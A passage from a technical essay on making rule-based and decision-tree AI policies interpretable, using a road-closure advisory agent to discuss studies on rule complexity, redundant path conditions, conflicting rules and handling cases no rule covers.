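Lage and colleagues (2019) separately varied several kinds of complexity in rule sets. New intermediate concepts slowed readers most. Longer rule sets also slowed them, and repeating a feature in several places mattered less. An intermediate concept is a label for a combination of tests. The road agent could define "storm" as snow of at least 30 cm with wind of at least 50 km/h, and then use "storm" in its rules. This shortens the rules, but the manager has to remember the definition or look it up.

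There is little evidence on whether people can read deep trees. Bin Rawshan and colleagues found no significant difference between trees with two and three levels, but both are small. The highway study used trees with at most four levels. Many learned policies are larger. Marton and colleagues, for example, trained trees of about 50 nodes. A person may be able to check one path of ten tests in a full ten-level tree, but is unlikely to grasp all 1,024 leaves.

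Some policies need many rules even though a person could state them in one sentence. Suppose the road agent also observes how much snow the ploughs can clear that day, which varies from 0 to 80 cm with the number of drivers. The right policy is to close the road if there is more snow than the ploughs can clear. If *x* is the ploughs' capacity and *y* is the snow, the boundary between closing and opening is the diagonal line *y* = *x*.

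An ordinary tree cannot draw this line, because each test compares one feature with a fixed number. Every leaf therefore covers a rectangle, and the tree has to approximate the diagonal with a staircase. With four steps, the policy looks like this:

| Ploughs can clear | Close if snow is at least |
|---|---|
| Under 20 cm | 10 cm |
| 20 cm to under 40 cm | 30 cm |
| 40 cm to under 60 cm | 50 cm |
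| 60 cm or more | 70 cm |

Each row stands for two rules, one for closing and one for opening, so there are eight rules. The rules are still wrong near the diagonal. If the ploughs can clear 38 cm and there are 32 cm of snow, the agent closes the road unnecessarily. If they can clear 22 cm and there are 28 cm, it wrongly leaves the road open.

It is easy to calculate how the error shrinks as the staircase gets finer. With *k* equal steps, each step is 80/*k* cm wide. The staircase and the diagonal enclose two small triangles per step, each with two sides of 40/*k* cm, so the area per step is 2 × ½ × (40/*k*)² = 1,600/*k*². For all *k* steps together this is 1,600/*k*, out of a total area of 80 × 80 = 6,400. If all combinations of snow and capacity are equally likely, then

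error = 1,600/(6,400*k*) = 1/(4*k*)

A tree with four steps has an error of about 6%. It needs 25 steps and 50 rules to reduce the error to 1%. Halving the error always doubles the number of rules.

Each explanation is still short, however. Five tests are enough to pick one of 25 steps, and a sixth compares the snow with the threshold for that step. The manager could check any one of the 50 rules in a few seconds and still miss that the policy just compares two quantities. The thresholds would also puzzle her, because nothing on the road changes when the ploughs' capacity passes 20 or 40 cm.

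One remedy is to give the agent a new feature, "snow minus plough capacity", so that a single test replaces the whole staircase of tests. Somebody has to think of the feature first, and the reader has to learn a new concept. Another remedy is to allow rules that compare two features directly, as Shahrzad and colleagues do. But their medical expert mistranslated a comparison of this kind.

Silva and colleagues took a third approach. During training, each test in their trees compares a weighted sum of all features with a threshold, so one test can represent a diagonal boundary. To make the finished tree readable, they keep only the feature with the largest weight in each test and divide the threshold by that weight. They also replace gradual transitions with yes-or-no tests and leave one action at each leaf. In the plough example, the learned test might be 1 × snow − 1 × capacity > 0. The conversion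 would keep snow and drop capacity, leaving "snow > 0", so the agent would close the road whenever there was any snow.

The table shows the average rewards before and after this conversion. Higher is better.

| Task | Tree, before | Tree, after | Rule list, before | Rule list, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 500 | 499.5 | 500 | 414.4 |
| Tracking wildfires | −32.0 | −36.4 | −32.3 | −39.8 |
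| StarCraft II mini-game | 6.6 | 4.2 | 11.3 | 0.7 |
| Moon landing | 97.9 | −88.0 | 84.5 | −78.4 |

The readable tree is nearly as good as the original at balancing a pole, but much worse at landing on the moon. The conversion makes several changes at once, so the table doesn't show how much of the loss comes from dropping features. The 15 participants in Silva and colleagues' study read policies for pole balancing, where the tree lost almost no performance.

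### Making large models smaller

The obvious response to a model that is too long is to cut it. Kodavanti and colleagues did this during training by rewarding rule sets for having fewer conditions. Lumadjeng and colleagues start from a finished model and measure what each cut costs. Their loan model calculates a score from 42 features by raising each feature *x*ⱼ to a power βⱼ and multiplying the results. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

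log |*z*| = log |α| + Σ βⱼ log *x*ⱼ

Features with small powers contribute little, so they are removed first. If every |log *x*ⱼ| is at most *L*, removing a set of features changes the log-score by at most *L* times the sum of their |βⱼ|.

Lumadjeng and colleagues showed readers a shorter equation with seven features. They also simplified this equation in three ways. A directional rule keeps only whether a high or low value of each feature raises the risk. A scorecard turns each feature into a yes-or-no condition worth one to five points. A tally counts how many conditions hold and, for loans, predicts a default if at least six of the seven do.

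The table shows how well each form picks out the rare bad cases, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect model scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.1 in both tasks.

| Form | Loan defaults | Online shopping fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Full equation | 0.886 | 0.647 |
| Fewer features | 0.885 | 0.647 |
| Directional rule | 0.642 | 0.639 |
| Scorecard | 0.329 | 0.333 |
| Tally | 0.300 | 0.291 |

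Dropping most of the loan features barely affected performance. Ignoring how strongly each feature counts, as the directional rule does, hurt performance substantially for loans but not for fraud. Turning measurements into yes-or-no conditions hurt performance the most in both tasks. Rules and trees also do this, but their learning algorithms choose the thresholds to separate the actions. Lumadjeng and colleagues cut each measurement at its median, so their figures exaggerate how much performance a well-made rule set would lose.

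Thirty-six people, mostly finance professionals and AI researchers, saw the four shorter forms. For every form, 92–100% of answers correctly identified how a stated condition affected the prediction. Identifying the effect of one condition is much easier than predicting the model's output for a whole case. A reader can know that a low total payment raises the risk of default without knowing what the model will predict for a customer who meets four of the seven conditions.

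The directional rule is especially hard to simulate. In words, it predicts a default when interest received is high, total payment is low, and so on for all seven features. This wording leaves out the threshold and the calculation, in which the model multiplies and divides the exact measurements, so a reader might reasonably think that all seven conditions must hold. The tally is easy to simulate once the reader knows the medians, but it was the least accurate form in both tasks.

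Participants found all three simplified forms easier to understand than the equation, but the form they preferred for practical use varied by profession. Finance professionals chose the directional rule in 57% of cases and one of the two point-based forms in 29%. AI researchers chose a point-based form in 72% of cases and the directional rule in 18%. The groups had only 14 and 20 people, so the exact percentages are uncertain. No participant knew how accurate the forms were, and the AI researchers mostly preferred the ones that performed worst.

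The tally is still a useful example of regrouping. Expressing "at least six of these seven conditions" as ordinary rules takes seven rules with six preconditions each, each leaving out a different condition. The tally replaces those 42 preconditions with one sentence about counting, but this works only when the conditions are about equally important.

### Letting people edit the rules

People may understand rules better if they help to write them. *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 43 university students and graduates in three tasks: predicting incomes, house prices and heart disease. One group could only read the AI's decision tree. A second group could edit it by hand, and a third could also ask a system called CoExplain to adjust the thresholds or reorganise the tree. The edited rules then changed the AI itself. In each task, participants predicted the AI's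 output for 20 cases, first without seeing the tree and then with it.

| Task | Read only | Edited by hand | Edited with CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, tree hidden | 66.6% | 80.6% | 81.4% |
| Income, tree visible | 77.1% | 87.5% | 91.9% |
| House prices, tree hidden | 61.6% | 82.5% | 80.6% |
| House prices, tree visible | 61.9% | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Heart disease, tree hidden | 60.5% | 89.2% | 84.4% |
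| Heart disease, tree visible | 74.4% | 92.8% | 93.9% |

The differences are large, and Chen and colleagues attribute them to the generation effect, the finding that people learn material better when they produce it themselves. But the groups predicted different AIs. People who edited the tree predicted a model built from their own rules, which is easier than predicting one built from someone else's. One participant explained that "the judgment process was written by myself". The experiment therefore doesn't show that editing helps people understand a policy they have to accept as it is.

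Chen and colleagues also deliberately trained the AI on data that followed a different pattern from the guideline they gave everyone for each task. The read-only group therefore had to predict an AI that conflicted with what they had just learned. For house prices, seeing the tree barely helped them. One participant objected that more bedrooms led to a lower price in part of the tree, "when logically it should be high". People seem to have trouble applying a rule they find implausible, even when it is on the screen. If the road agent closed the road for light snow but not for heavy snow, the manager might well misread the rule as its opposite.

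Editing also changed the AI's accuracy. On data like that used to train the original AI, the read-only version was 78.9% accurate, against 59.8% for the trees edited by hand and 69.9% for those edited with CoExplain. On data that matched the guideline, the read-only version was the least accurate, at 49.5%, against 71.4% for hand editing and 75.7% for CoExplain. So the edits made the AI more accurate where the participants' background knowledge was right and less accurate where it was wrong. If the manager raised the wind threshold in R1 from 50 to 60 km/h because a new barrier shelters the road, the agent would probably give better advice. If she raised it because closures annoy her, the advice would get worse even though she understood the rule perfectly.

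CoExplain mainly saved effort. Participants spent an average of 3.4 minutes editing with it, compared with 7.2 minutes by hand. In an earlier study with 14 people, Chen and colleagues found that participants were happy to decide which features mattered and in what order, but struggled to choose exact thresholds. Several wanted help with medical values such as a normal blood pressure. Participants who later used CoExplain accepted about 90% of its changes, though some complained when it removed features they cared about or rearranged their tests.

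Tambwekar and colleagues asked people to describe in ordinary language how a taxi or a car on a highway should behave, and a neural network translated each description into a decision tree. The network reproduced the whole intended tree in 87% of the taxi cases and 81% of the highway cases. Reinforcement learning can then improve the policy, but it also changes the tree's tests, so the person who wrote the description has to read the new tree before relying on it.

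Chen and colleagues limited their trees to four levels and 16 leaves so that participants could cope with them. For larger models, they suggest dividing the policy into modules that people could read and edit separately, but they have not tested this. For example, the road agent could have one module for snow clearance and another for avalanches. The manager would then need to understand how the modules combine as well as the rules inside each one.

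## Whether the preconditions of the rule that fired are the reason

A person can read a rule correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Imagine a simpler road agent that closes the road for heavy snow, high wind or fast warming, and otherwise opens it. Any one of the three is enough. Its policy is a tree that tests them in turn, which gives these four paths:

- if snow is at least 30 cm, close;
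- if snow is under 30 cm and wind is at least 50 km/h, close;
- if snow is under 30 cm, wind is under 50 km/h and warming is at least 5 °C, close;
- if snow is under 30 cm, wind is under 50 km/h and warming is under 5 °C, open.

One morning there are 10 cm of snow, the wind is at 20 km/h and the warming is 9 °C. The manager reads:

> Close the road, because snow is under 30 cm (today 10 cm), wind is under 50 km/h (today 20 km/h) and warming is at least 5 °C (today 9 °C).

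Every statement in this message is true, and the path shown did produce the advice, so premise 1 holds. But light snow and a gentle wind are no reason to close a road. The warming alone justifies closing it, and the manager can't tell that from the message, so premise 3 fails.

### Sufficient reasons

To test premise 3, we need an exact account of what it means for some facts to be the reason for the advice. Let *v* be the present case, *S* a set of features and *a*(*x*) the advice that the policy gives in any case *x*. The set *S* fixes the advice if

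for every possible case *x*: if *x*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ for all *i* in *S*, then *a*(*x*) = *a*(*v*)

A set of features *S* fixes the advice if the advice stays the same whenever the features in *S* keep today's values, whatever happens to the others. *S* is a sufficient reason if it fixes the advice and would stop doing so if it lost any one of its features. On the morning above, the warming is a sufficient reason. Snow, wind and warming together also fix the advice, but they aren't a sufficient reason, because the warming fixes it without the other two.

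Researchers also call a sufficient reason an abductive explanation. Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, dates the concept to 2018 and 2019, when one group arrived at it from the logic of abduction and another from the theory of Boolean functions. He also extends the concept to models that output a number. For example, the designer of an agent that recommends speed limits could count two limits as the same advice when they differ by no more than a chosen amount.

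Taken literally, the formula gives the reason as "warming is exactly 9 °C", which is true but not very informative. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) therefore defines a second version for trees, which replaces today's values with the tests on the path. The reason then becomes "warming is at least 5 °C", which covers every case that takes the same path.

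A sufficient reason need not be the only one. Suppose there are 10 cm of snow, a 60 km/h wind and 9 °C of warming. The path stops at the wind test, so the manager sees the wind as the reason. But the warming, which the path never reaches, would also have closed the road. If she knows that the wind gauge reads too high, she might dismiss the advice and be wrong. Izza and colleagues restrict themselves to reasons that use the tests on the path, because the others don't explain why the case ended at that leaf. The manager would need a separate, contrastive explanation to learn what would have to differ for the agent to recommend opening the road.

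### Why paths contain redundant conditions

A condition on a path is redundant if the other conditions on the path are enough to determine the advice. This happens when the branch not taken would have led to the same action. The small tree in the first section, which tests only snow and wind, has no redundant conditions because each of its three leaves recommends a different action. In the tree above, three leaves recommend closing the road, and the paths to two of them contain redundant conditions.

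A better learning algorithm would not have helped. Izza and colleagues prove that for some policies every correct tree has this flaw. They take *m* yes-or-no features and a policy that gives one answer if at least one feature is "yes" and another answer if all are "no":

*f*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₘ) = *x*₁ or *x*₂ or … or *x*ₘ

The proof covers any tree that is right in every case and doesn't test a feature whose value is already known. In terms of the road, it goes like this:

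1. The root has to test some feature. If the value is "yes", the road should close whatever the other features are, so this branch ends at a leaf.
2. If the value is "no", nothing is settled yet. The road should still close if any of the other *m* − 1 features is "yes", which is the same problem with one feature fewer.
3. The "no" branches therefore continue until the tree has tested every feature. If the last value is also "no", the road should open.
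4. If the last value is "yes", the road should close. The path to this leaf has *m* conditions, of which *m* − 1 are "no" and one is "yes". The single "yes" is a sufficient reason.

The argument holds for any order of the tests. With ten features, one path has ten conditions when one would be enough, and the ten closing paths have 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 conditions in total. A rule set can express the same policy with ten rules of one precondition each and a default rule that opens the road. The precondition of each of these ten rules is a sufficient reason to close the road. For a policy like this, a designer who cares about explanations should prefer the rule set to the tree.

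Few real policies are a pure "or", so it matters how often redundancy occurs in practice. Izza and colleagues trained trees on 67 public datasets with two programs. They limited Interpretable AI (IAI), which searches for optimal trees, to six tests per path. The other, ITI, is an older learner that adjusts its tree as data comes in. On average, 32.1% of the paths in the IAI trees and 46.9% of those in the ITI trees contained at least one redundant feature.

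Redundancy varies widely around these averages. In IAI's tree for a dataset about cars, 86% of the 22 paths were redundant, while none of the 61 paths in its tree for handwritten digits were. The number of possible answers probably explains part of this difference. With ten digits to choose from, the branch not taken is less likely to lead to the same answer. Siala and colleagues found a moderate negative correlation between redundancy and the number of answers in the trees they studied. Advisory agents often choose among only a few actions, so their trees may be more prone to redundancy.

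Optimal trees tend to be smaller than greedy ones, but they can have redundant paths too. Izza and colleagues examined optimal sparse trees from earlier papers, whose algorithms penalise every extra leaf to keep the tree readable, and found that between 55% and 75% of the paths contained unnecessary checks. One of these trees classifies finished games of noughts and crosses by checking whether certain squares contain an "x". Its longest path checks five squares, but two of them, the top right and bottom right, are enough to determine the answer.

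For complex datasets, ITI grew much deeper trees. The table shows one path from each of four trees.

| Dataset | Tests on the path | Features in a sufficient reason | Different sufficient reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 16 | 8 | 2 |
| kddcup | 27 | 12–13 | 8 |
| ann-thyroid | 40 | 5–6 | 3 |
| coil2000 | 10 | 2–4 | 39 |

ITI often tests the same feature several times on one path, so repetition explains part of the gap between the second and third columns. Even so, a reader could not pick out the five or six features that matter from a list of 40 tests.

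### Pruning a path

Fortunately, software can remove the redundant conditions quickly. Izza and colleagues describe a method that works on any tree that tests one feature at a time:

1. Start with all the features on the path that produced the advice.
2. Release one of them, which means allowing it to take any value.
3. Walk down the tree from the root. At a test on a released feature, or on a feature that isn't on the path, follow every branch. At a test on any other feature, follow only the branches that are compatible with the path.
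4. If the walk reaches a leaf with a different action, the released feature matters, so put it back. Otherwise leave it out for good.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each of the other features. Those that remain are a sufficient reason.

On the morning with 10 cm of snow, the software first releases snow. The walk follows both branches at the root. One leads straight to "close", and the other leads past the wind test to the warming test and again to "close", so snow stays out. The same happens with wind. When the software releases warming as well, the walk reaches the leaf marked "open", so it puts warming back. The manager now reads:

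> Close the road, because warming is at least 5 °C (today 9 °C).

The software needs to try releasing each feature only once, because if releasing a feature can change the advice, it still can after further features are released. The work grows at most in proportion to the size of the tree multiplied by the number of features. In the experiments, removing the redundancy from a whole IAI tree took 0.06 seconds on average, compared with 70 seconds to train it.

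The order in which the software tries the features can affect the result, since a path may have several sufficient reasons. The coil2000 path had 39, each with two to four features. Finding the one with the fewest features is NP-hard, even for a tree. A designer can avoid that problem by choosing the order, for instance by releasing first the features that the manager can't check for herself.

### Redundant conditions as context

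Izza and colleagues conclude that people should not consider decision trees interpretable if interpretability means having succinct explanations. Someone who prefers to see the full path can reasonably reject that definition. The original message told the manager that snow and wind were low, so only the warming had closed the road. If she then learned that the thermometer was broken, she could work out that the agent might well have recommended opening the road. She couldn't work this out from the pruned message alone, because it doesn't mention snow or wind.

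This is a good argument for showing her the other measurements, but not for putting them after the word "because". Izza and colleagues discuss a published tree for predicting whether offenders will reoffend. For a 20-year-old with two prior offences and no juvenile crimes, the path to "yes" includes all three facts. The tree would give the same answer for an otherwise identical person with juvenile crimes, but a reader would naturally take the clean juvenile record as part of the reason for the prediction.

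The road agent could keep the two kinds of information apart:

> Close the road, because warming is at least 5 °C (today 9 °C). Snow (10 cm) and wind (20 km/h) are too low to close the road today.

This keeps the context without presenting light snow as a reason. It works for two extra measurements but not for 30, so the designer still has to leave out most of the context on long paths.

How much readers gain from pruning is an open question. Izza and colleagues suggest that unnecessary conditions could distract a doctor from the symptoms that matter, but they tested trees, not readers. Lage and colleagues found that longer rule sets slow people down, which gives some support to pruning but doesn't show that people who see a full path misjudge the advice more often.

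### Rules that disagree

A path through a decision tree determines the advice even if some of its conditions are redundant, because every case that meets those conditions ends at the same leaf. A rule from a rule set may not determine the advice, but in the original road agent, R1's preconditions did so on morning A because the four rules never disagree. Whether 40 cm of snow would have been enough without the wind depends on what the agent does when no rule fires.

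Now suppose that somebody adds a fifth rule:

- **R5:** if warming is at least 8 °C, restrict.

On a morning with 40 cm of snow, wind at 20 km/h and warming of 9 °C, R2 recommends closing the road and R5 recommends restricting traffic. R2's preconditions hold, but they don't determine the advice by themselves, because the agent must also choose between the two rules.

If the designer decides that closing always takes priority over restricting, R2's preconditions are again enough for the agent to recommend closing. But R5's preconditions then don't reliably predict the advice, since fast warming leads to a restriction on some mornings and a closure on others.

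If R5 always wins instead, perhaps because it did better on past cases, the agent recommends restricting traffic. This also changes the reason for closing the road on mornings when R5 doesn't fire. With 40 cm of snow, wind at 20 km/h and warming of 6 °C, R2 fires alone, and the manager reads that snow is at least 30 cm and warming is at least 5 °C. But the advice would change at 8 °C, so the full reason includes "warming is under 8 °C", which is not in R2. From R2 alone, she might reasonably conclude that even faster warming would be a stronger reason to close.

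If the agent picks at random among the rules that fire, the weather does not determine which advice it gives. If two rules can conflict, the preconditions of at least one are not enough to determine the advice, however the agent chooses between them.

Siala and colleagues show when a person can safely take a rule's preconditions as the reason for the advice. If the rule that fires can't conflict with any other rule, its preconditions determine the advice. If the rule set also has no conflicts elsewhere and the rule has no redundant preconditions, its preconditions are a sufficient reason. Their proofs cover preconditions that name an exact value, such as "colour is blue".

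A precondition can be redundant because of the other preconditions in its rule. If only adults earn a salary, a rule that requires a salary doesn't also need to require an age over 10. A precondition can also be redundant because of another rule. If R1 also required warming under 5 °C, removing that precondition would change nothing, because R2 already closes the road when there is heavy snow and warming of at least 5 °C.

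Siala and colleagues measure conflict by taking all pairs of rules that recommend different things and calculating what share of them could fire together. The road agent with R5 has eight such pairs. R5 can fire together with R1, R2 and R4, so three of the eight pairs conflict, or 37.5%. The rules had no conflicts before R5 was added.

They then tested four common learning tools on public datasets. Scikit-learn and IAI learn trees, and Orange and Boomer learn rule sets. The table covers the classification models whose analysis finished within an hour. The redundancy columns count only conditions made redundant by another rule or path, and the share is an average over the models that have such conditions.

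| Tool | Models | Models with redundant conditions | Share of conditions that are redundant | Conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn (trees) | 175 | 175 | 33% | None |
| IAI (trees) | 177 | 135 | 10% | None |
| Orange (rule sets) | 115 | 13 | About 0% | 50% |
| Boomer (rule sets) | 164 | 20 | About 0% | 99% |

Premise 3 fails for both trees and rule sets. A tree path often includes unnecessary conditions, whereas a rule's preconditions are often too few to determine the advice. The tree's fault is less serious, because the path still determines the advice and software can remove the redundant conditions in a fraction of a second. The table also suggests that optimal trees are less redundant than greedy ones, although three quarters of the IAI trees still had redundant conditions.

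The conflict figures probably overstate how often users would encounter conflicts. Siala and colleagues gave their software only basic facts about each feature, for example that a length of 17 can't also be more than 30, so they counted two rules as conflicting even if the two never fire together in reality. If fast warming never came with a strong wind, R1 and R5 would never disagree on an actual morning. Someone who knows the road could add such facts and get a lower figure.

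Siala and colleagues also looked at Anchors, a well-known method that explains a black box's answer in a single case with a rule called an anchor. The anchor's conditions are supposed to be enough for the black box to give that answer. When two anchors conflict, the conditions of at least one are not enough. The researchers generated anchors for four types of model on three datasets and found conflicts in all 12 combinations. Between 0.25% and 9.4% of the pairs of anchors with different answers conflicted. For a neural network that predicted incomes, 597 anchors produced 3,212 conflicting pairs.

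One response is to require less than certainty. Marques-Silva notes that the definition also has a probabilistic form, in which a set of facts fixes the advice if the probability of the same advice, given those facts, is exactly 1. A designer could lower this threshold to 0.95. If R5 always took priority but warming of 8 °C were rare, R2's preconditions might still count as the reason for closing the road. This keeps explanations short, but the manager would be most likely to make a mistake on unusual mornings, when she most needs to know what the advice depends on.

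### Default rules and rule lists

A default rule has no preconditions, so the reason for its advice has to come from the other rules. Suppose the road agent again has only R1 to R4, but this time with a default rule that restricts traffic. On a morning with 20 cm of snow and wind at 30 km/h, none of the four rules fires. The agent could tell the manager that none of them fired, but she would learn very little from it.

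A better explanation shows why every rule with different advice failed. R1 and R2 would have closed the road, and both failed because there was less than 30 cm of snow. R4 would have opened it, and it failed because there was at least 10 cm. R3 also failed, but it recommends restricting traffic, so the explanation can ignore it. The manager can therefore read:

> Restrict traffic, because snow is at least 10 cm but under 30 cm (today 20 cm).

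This is a sufficient reason, and it is as easy to read as any of the four rules. Others are longer. With 40 cm of snow, wind at 45 km/h and warming of 4 °C, the explanation must include the wind to rule out R1, the warming to rule out R2 and the snow to rule out R4. Siala and colleagues' Orange models had 175 rules on average, and ruling out all those with different advice could take a long list of facts.

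The default rule also affects the reasons for other advice. If it closed the road instead of restricting traffic, 30 cm of snow would always be enough to close the road, and the wind in R1 and the warming in R2 would be redundant.

In a rule list, every rule except the first has a similar problem. Suppose the agent used this list:

1. If snow is at least 30 cm, close.
2. Otherwise, if wind is at least 50 km/h, restrict.
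3. Otherwise, open.

With 10 cm of snow and wind at 60 km/h, the second rule fires. If the manager reads only "restrict traffic, because wind is at least 50 km/h", she will wrongly expect the same advice in the same wind with 40 cm of snow. The full reason also includes "snow is under 30 cm", which she can get only from the first rule.

With three rules, anyone can add the missing condition, but with a long list this is much harder. To confirm that a set of facts determines the advice, one has to show that no possible case with those facts ends at a rule with a different action. A case reaches the tenth rule only if it fails the first nine, and it can fail each of them on any precondition. If each rule has three preconditions, there are 3⁹ = 19,683 ways to choose one failed precondition from each of the nine, and many of the combinations contradict each other. With a tree, one only has to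 compare the facts with each path in turn.

Siala and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Marques-Silva and Ignatiev that finding any sufficient reason for a rule list, not just the smallest, is NP-hard. For decision trees, only finding the smallest is NP-hard. Siala and colleagues left rule lists out of their experiments because of this result.

However, NP-hardness describes the worst case, and Marques-Silva stresses that modern solvers often handle such problems well in practice. An agent with a rule list could therefore often compute a sufficient reason and show it to the manager, who shouldn't have to work it out herself from the rule that fired.

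### Rules that vote

Boomer's rules conflict almost everywhere because they are meant to. It combines many weak rules into an accurate model by adding up their contributions, so no single rule decides, as in NeuroRule. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Rule Ensembles*, apply the same idea to agents that learn by trial and error. Each action *a* has its own rules, which estimate its Q-value in situation *s*:

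*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ βᵢ φᵢ(*s*)

Here φᵢ(*s*) is 1 if rule *i* fires and 0 if it doesn't, and βᵢ is the rule's weight, which can be negative. The agent takes the action with the highest total. During training, the algorithm repeatedly removes the rule with the weight closest to zero, recalculates the other weights and looks for a better rule to take its place. It stops when the replacement no longer reduces the error. Yang and colleagues report that their agents matched or beat standard neural network methods in seven classic test environments.

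As an explanation, they propose to show which rules contributed to each action's total. This is an accurate account of the calculation, but it can leave out part of the reason. Suppose a voting road agent uses these points:

- closing gets 3 points if snow is at least 30 cm and 2 points if wind is at least 50 km/h;
- restricting gets 4 points if warming is at least 5 °C;
- opening always gets 1 point.

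On a morning with 40 cm of snow, wind at 20 km/h and warming of 2 °C, closing wins with 3 points against 0 for restricting and 1 for opening. All 3 points for closing come from the snow, but the snow alone doesn't guarantee that advice, because restricting would win by 4 points to 3 if the warming reached 5 °C. The sufficient reason is "snow is at least 30 cm and warming is under 5 °C", and the warming condition comes from a rule that didn't fire.

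If the wind were at 60 km/h, closing would have 5 points and restricting could get at most 4, so snow and wind would determine the advice regardless of the warming. The agent can check whether any set of facts determines the advice by testing whether the lowest total the recommended action could still get is higher than the highest total any other action could get.

The check is quick, but it may keep more facts than necessary because it assumes that all the rules in favour of another action could fire together. That may be impossible, for example if one rule needs heavy snow and another needs light snow. Siala and colleagues point out that finding a reason with no unnecessary facts is computationally hard when many rules vote. For the manager, a reason with one unnecessary fact is still safer than a list of contributions that leaves out the warming.

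## When no rule fits exactly

On morning B there are 40 cm of snow, the wind is at 45 km/h and the warming is 4 °C, so none of the four rules fires. If the agent follows R1 as the closest matching rule and words its message as it did on morning A, the manager reads:

> Close the road, because snow is at least 30 cm (today 40 cm) and wind is at least 50 km/h (today 45 km/h).

The part about the wind is false. Whether the agent can give her a better reason depends on how it chose the action. When no rule fits, designers can have the agent choose in several ways.

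### Why learned rules leave gaps

A learning algorithm can check that its rules cover every past case, but not that they cover cases nobody has recorded. It also tends to make narrow rules. RIPPER, for example, starts a rule with no preconditions and adds tests until the rule covers no past case with a different action. Pruning then removes some of these tests. Each remaining test excludes some situations, which other rules may not cover.

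When no rule applies, RIPPER uses a default rule that predicts the most common action. In *FURIA*, Hühn and Hüllermeier (2009) object that this biases the model towards that action. Their algorithm, also called FURIA, modifies RIPPER to learn a separate, unordered set of rules for each action, with no default. It also skips much of the pruning, so its rules are more specific. On average, FURIA learned 25.4 rules with 2.5 conditions each, compared with 15.5 rules with 1.7 conditions each for RIPPER.

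FURIA narrows the gaps between rules by letting preconditions hold partly. The wind precondition of R1 might hold fully from 50 km/h, not at all at 40 km/h or below, and partly in between. At 45 km/h it would hold to a degree of (45 − 40)/(50 − 40) = 0.5. FURIA multiplies the degrees of all the preconditions, so on morning B, R1 would fire to a degree of 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. At 39 km/h, however, R1 would not fire at all, and the agent would again need another way to choose.

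### Dropping preconditions until a rule fits

Rule stretching removes preconditions from the rules until they cover the present case. Hühn and Hüllermeier took the idea from Eineborg and Boström (2001). They delete every precondition that fails, check how accurate each shortened rule is on the training data, and follow the most accurate one. On morning B, R1 and R2 become "if snow is at least 30 cm, close", R4 becomes "if wind is under 50 km/h, open", and R3 loses both its preconditions.

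Suppose the agent learned from 100 past mornings. Closing was right on 20 of them, restricting on 30 and opening on 50. On 20 mornings there was at least 30 cm of snow, and closing was right on 16 of those (80%). On 80 mornings the wind was under 50 km/h, and opening was right on 50 of those (62.5%). The shortened rule for closing was right more often, so the agent recommends closing.

This method has to keep all the training data and re-evaluate every rule for each new case. Storing the results in advance is no easy way out, because a rule with ten preconditions has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible shortened versions. FURIA therefore treats the preconditions as a list, in the order in which the algorithm learned them. It cuts the list at the first one that fails and drops everything after it, so a rule with ten preconditions has only ten shortened versions. FURIA gives each shortened rule the score

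(*p* + 1)/(*p* + *n* + 2) × (*k* + 1)/(*m* + 2)

where *p* and *n* are the numbers of training cases that the shortened rule gets right and wrong, and *k* is how many of the original *m* preconditions remain. The first factor rewards accuracy, and the second penalises heavy cutting.

If the algorithm learned the road preconditions in the order in which they are written, R1 and R2 each keep one precondition out of two and score 17/22 × 2/4 ≈ 0.39. R4 fails at its first precondition, so it also loses the one about wind, although that one holds. It scores 51/102 × 1/4 ≈ 0.13, and R3 scores 31/102 × 1/4 ≈ 0.08. The agent can tell the manager:

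> Close the road, because snow is at least 30 cm (today 40 cm).

This is true, and it is the rule that determined the advice. With these figures it is also a sufficient reason, because whenever there are 30 cm of snow, R1 fires, R2 fires, or the shortened rule is chosen.

But it may be poor advice. The 16 successes include mornings on which R1 or R2 fired without stretching. If those mornings account for 15 of the successes, closing was right on only one of the other five mornings with heavy snow, the ones that resemble morning B. This is likely to happen often, because a rule learner adds a test such as "wind at least 50 km/h" to correct mistakes the rule made without it.

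Even so, stretching seems to work better than a default rule. Hühn and Hüllermeier found that both kinds of stretching were more accurate than predicting the most common class on 42 of 45 datasets. They found the two kinds comparable, with 26 wins for FURIA's version, 19 for the older one and one tie, although these counts add up to 46 rather than 45. They also tried copying the answer of the single most similar training case whenever no rule fired. This beat the older kind of stretching on 35 of the 45 datasets, which suggests that neighbouring cases contain information the shortened rules have lost.

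### Scoring partial matches

An agent can also leave the rules as they are and score how well each one matches. SAMUEL, the system that learned to steer a plane away from a missile, gives each rule a match score equal to the number of its conditions that hold. The rules with the highest score form the match set, so the set is never empty, even when no rule matches completely. Any rules that do match completely usually have the highest score.

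Morning B meets the snow precondition of R1 and R2 and the wind precondition of R4. Those three rules each score 1, and R3 scores 0. Counting met preconditions therefore ties closing with opening, although R1 misses by 5 km/h of wind and R4 by 30 cm of snow.

SAMUEL then uses the strength of each rule, which is a prediction of its payoff. An action's bid is the strength of its strongest rule in the match set, and the system picks an action at random with probabilities proportional to the bids. Grefenstette and colleagues count only the strongest rule for each action so that many weak rules can't combine to win. If R1 had a strength of 600, R2 of 500 and R4 of 200, the bids would be 600 for closing and 200 for opening, so the agent would recommend closing 75% of the time and opening 25% of the time. Random choices are useful while an agent is learning in a simulator, but a manager who got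 different advice on two identical mornings would rightly want to know why.

LERS, another rule-learning system, adds up the evidence from several rules. As *Classification Systems* explains, LERS calculates the support for each class by

support = Σ specificity × strength

over the rules for that class that match the case. Specificity is the number of conditions in the rule, and strength here means the number of training cases that the rule classified correctly. The class with the most support wins.

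If only complete matches count, every action has a support of zero on morning B. A designer could let partial matches count by multiplying each term by the share of preconditions that hold. Suppose R1 was right on 12 past mornings, R2 on 8 and R4 on 45. Closing gets ½ × 2 × 12 + ½ × 2 × 8 = 20 points and opening gets ½ × 2 × 45 = 45, so the agent would recommend opening a road under 40 cm of snow. R4 wins because most mornings are harmless, so it has had many chances to be right. Strength here counts only a rule's successes, not its errors, so it favours rules for common situations even when they barely fit.

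### Building a rule from similar cases

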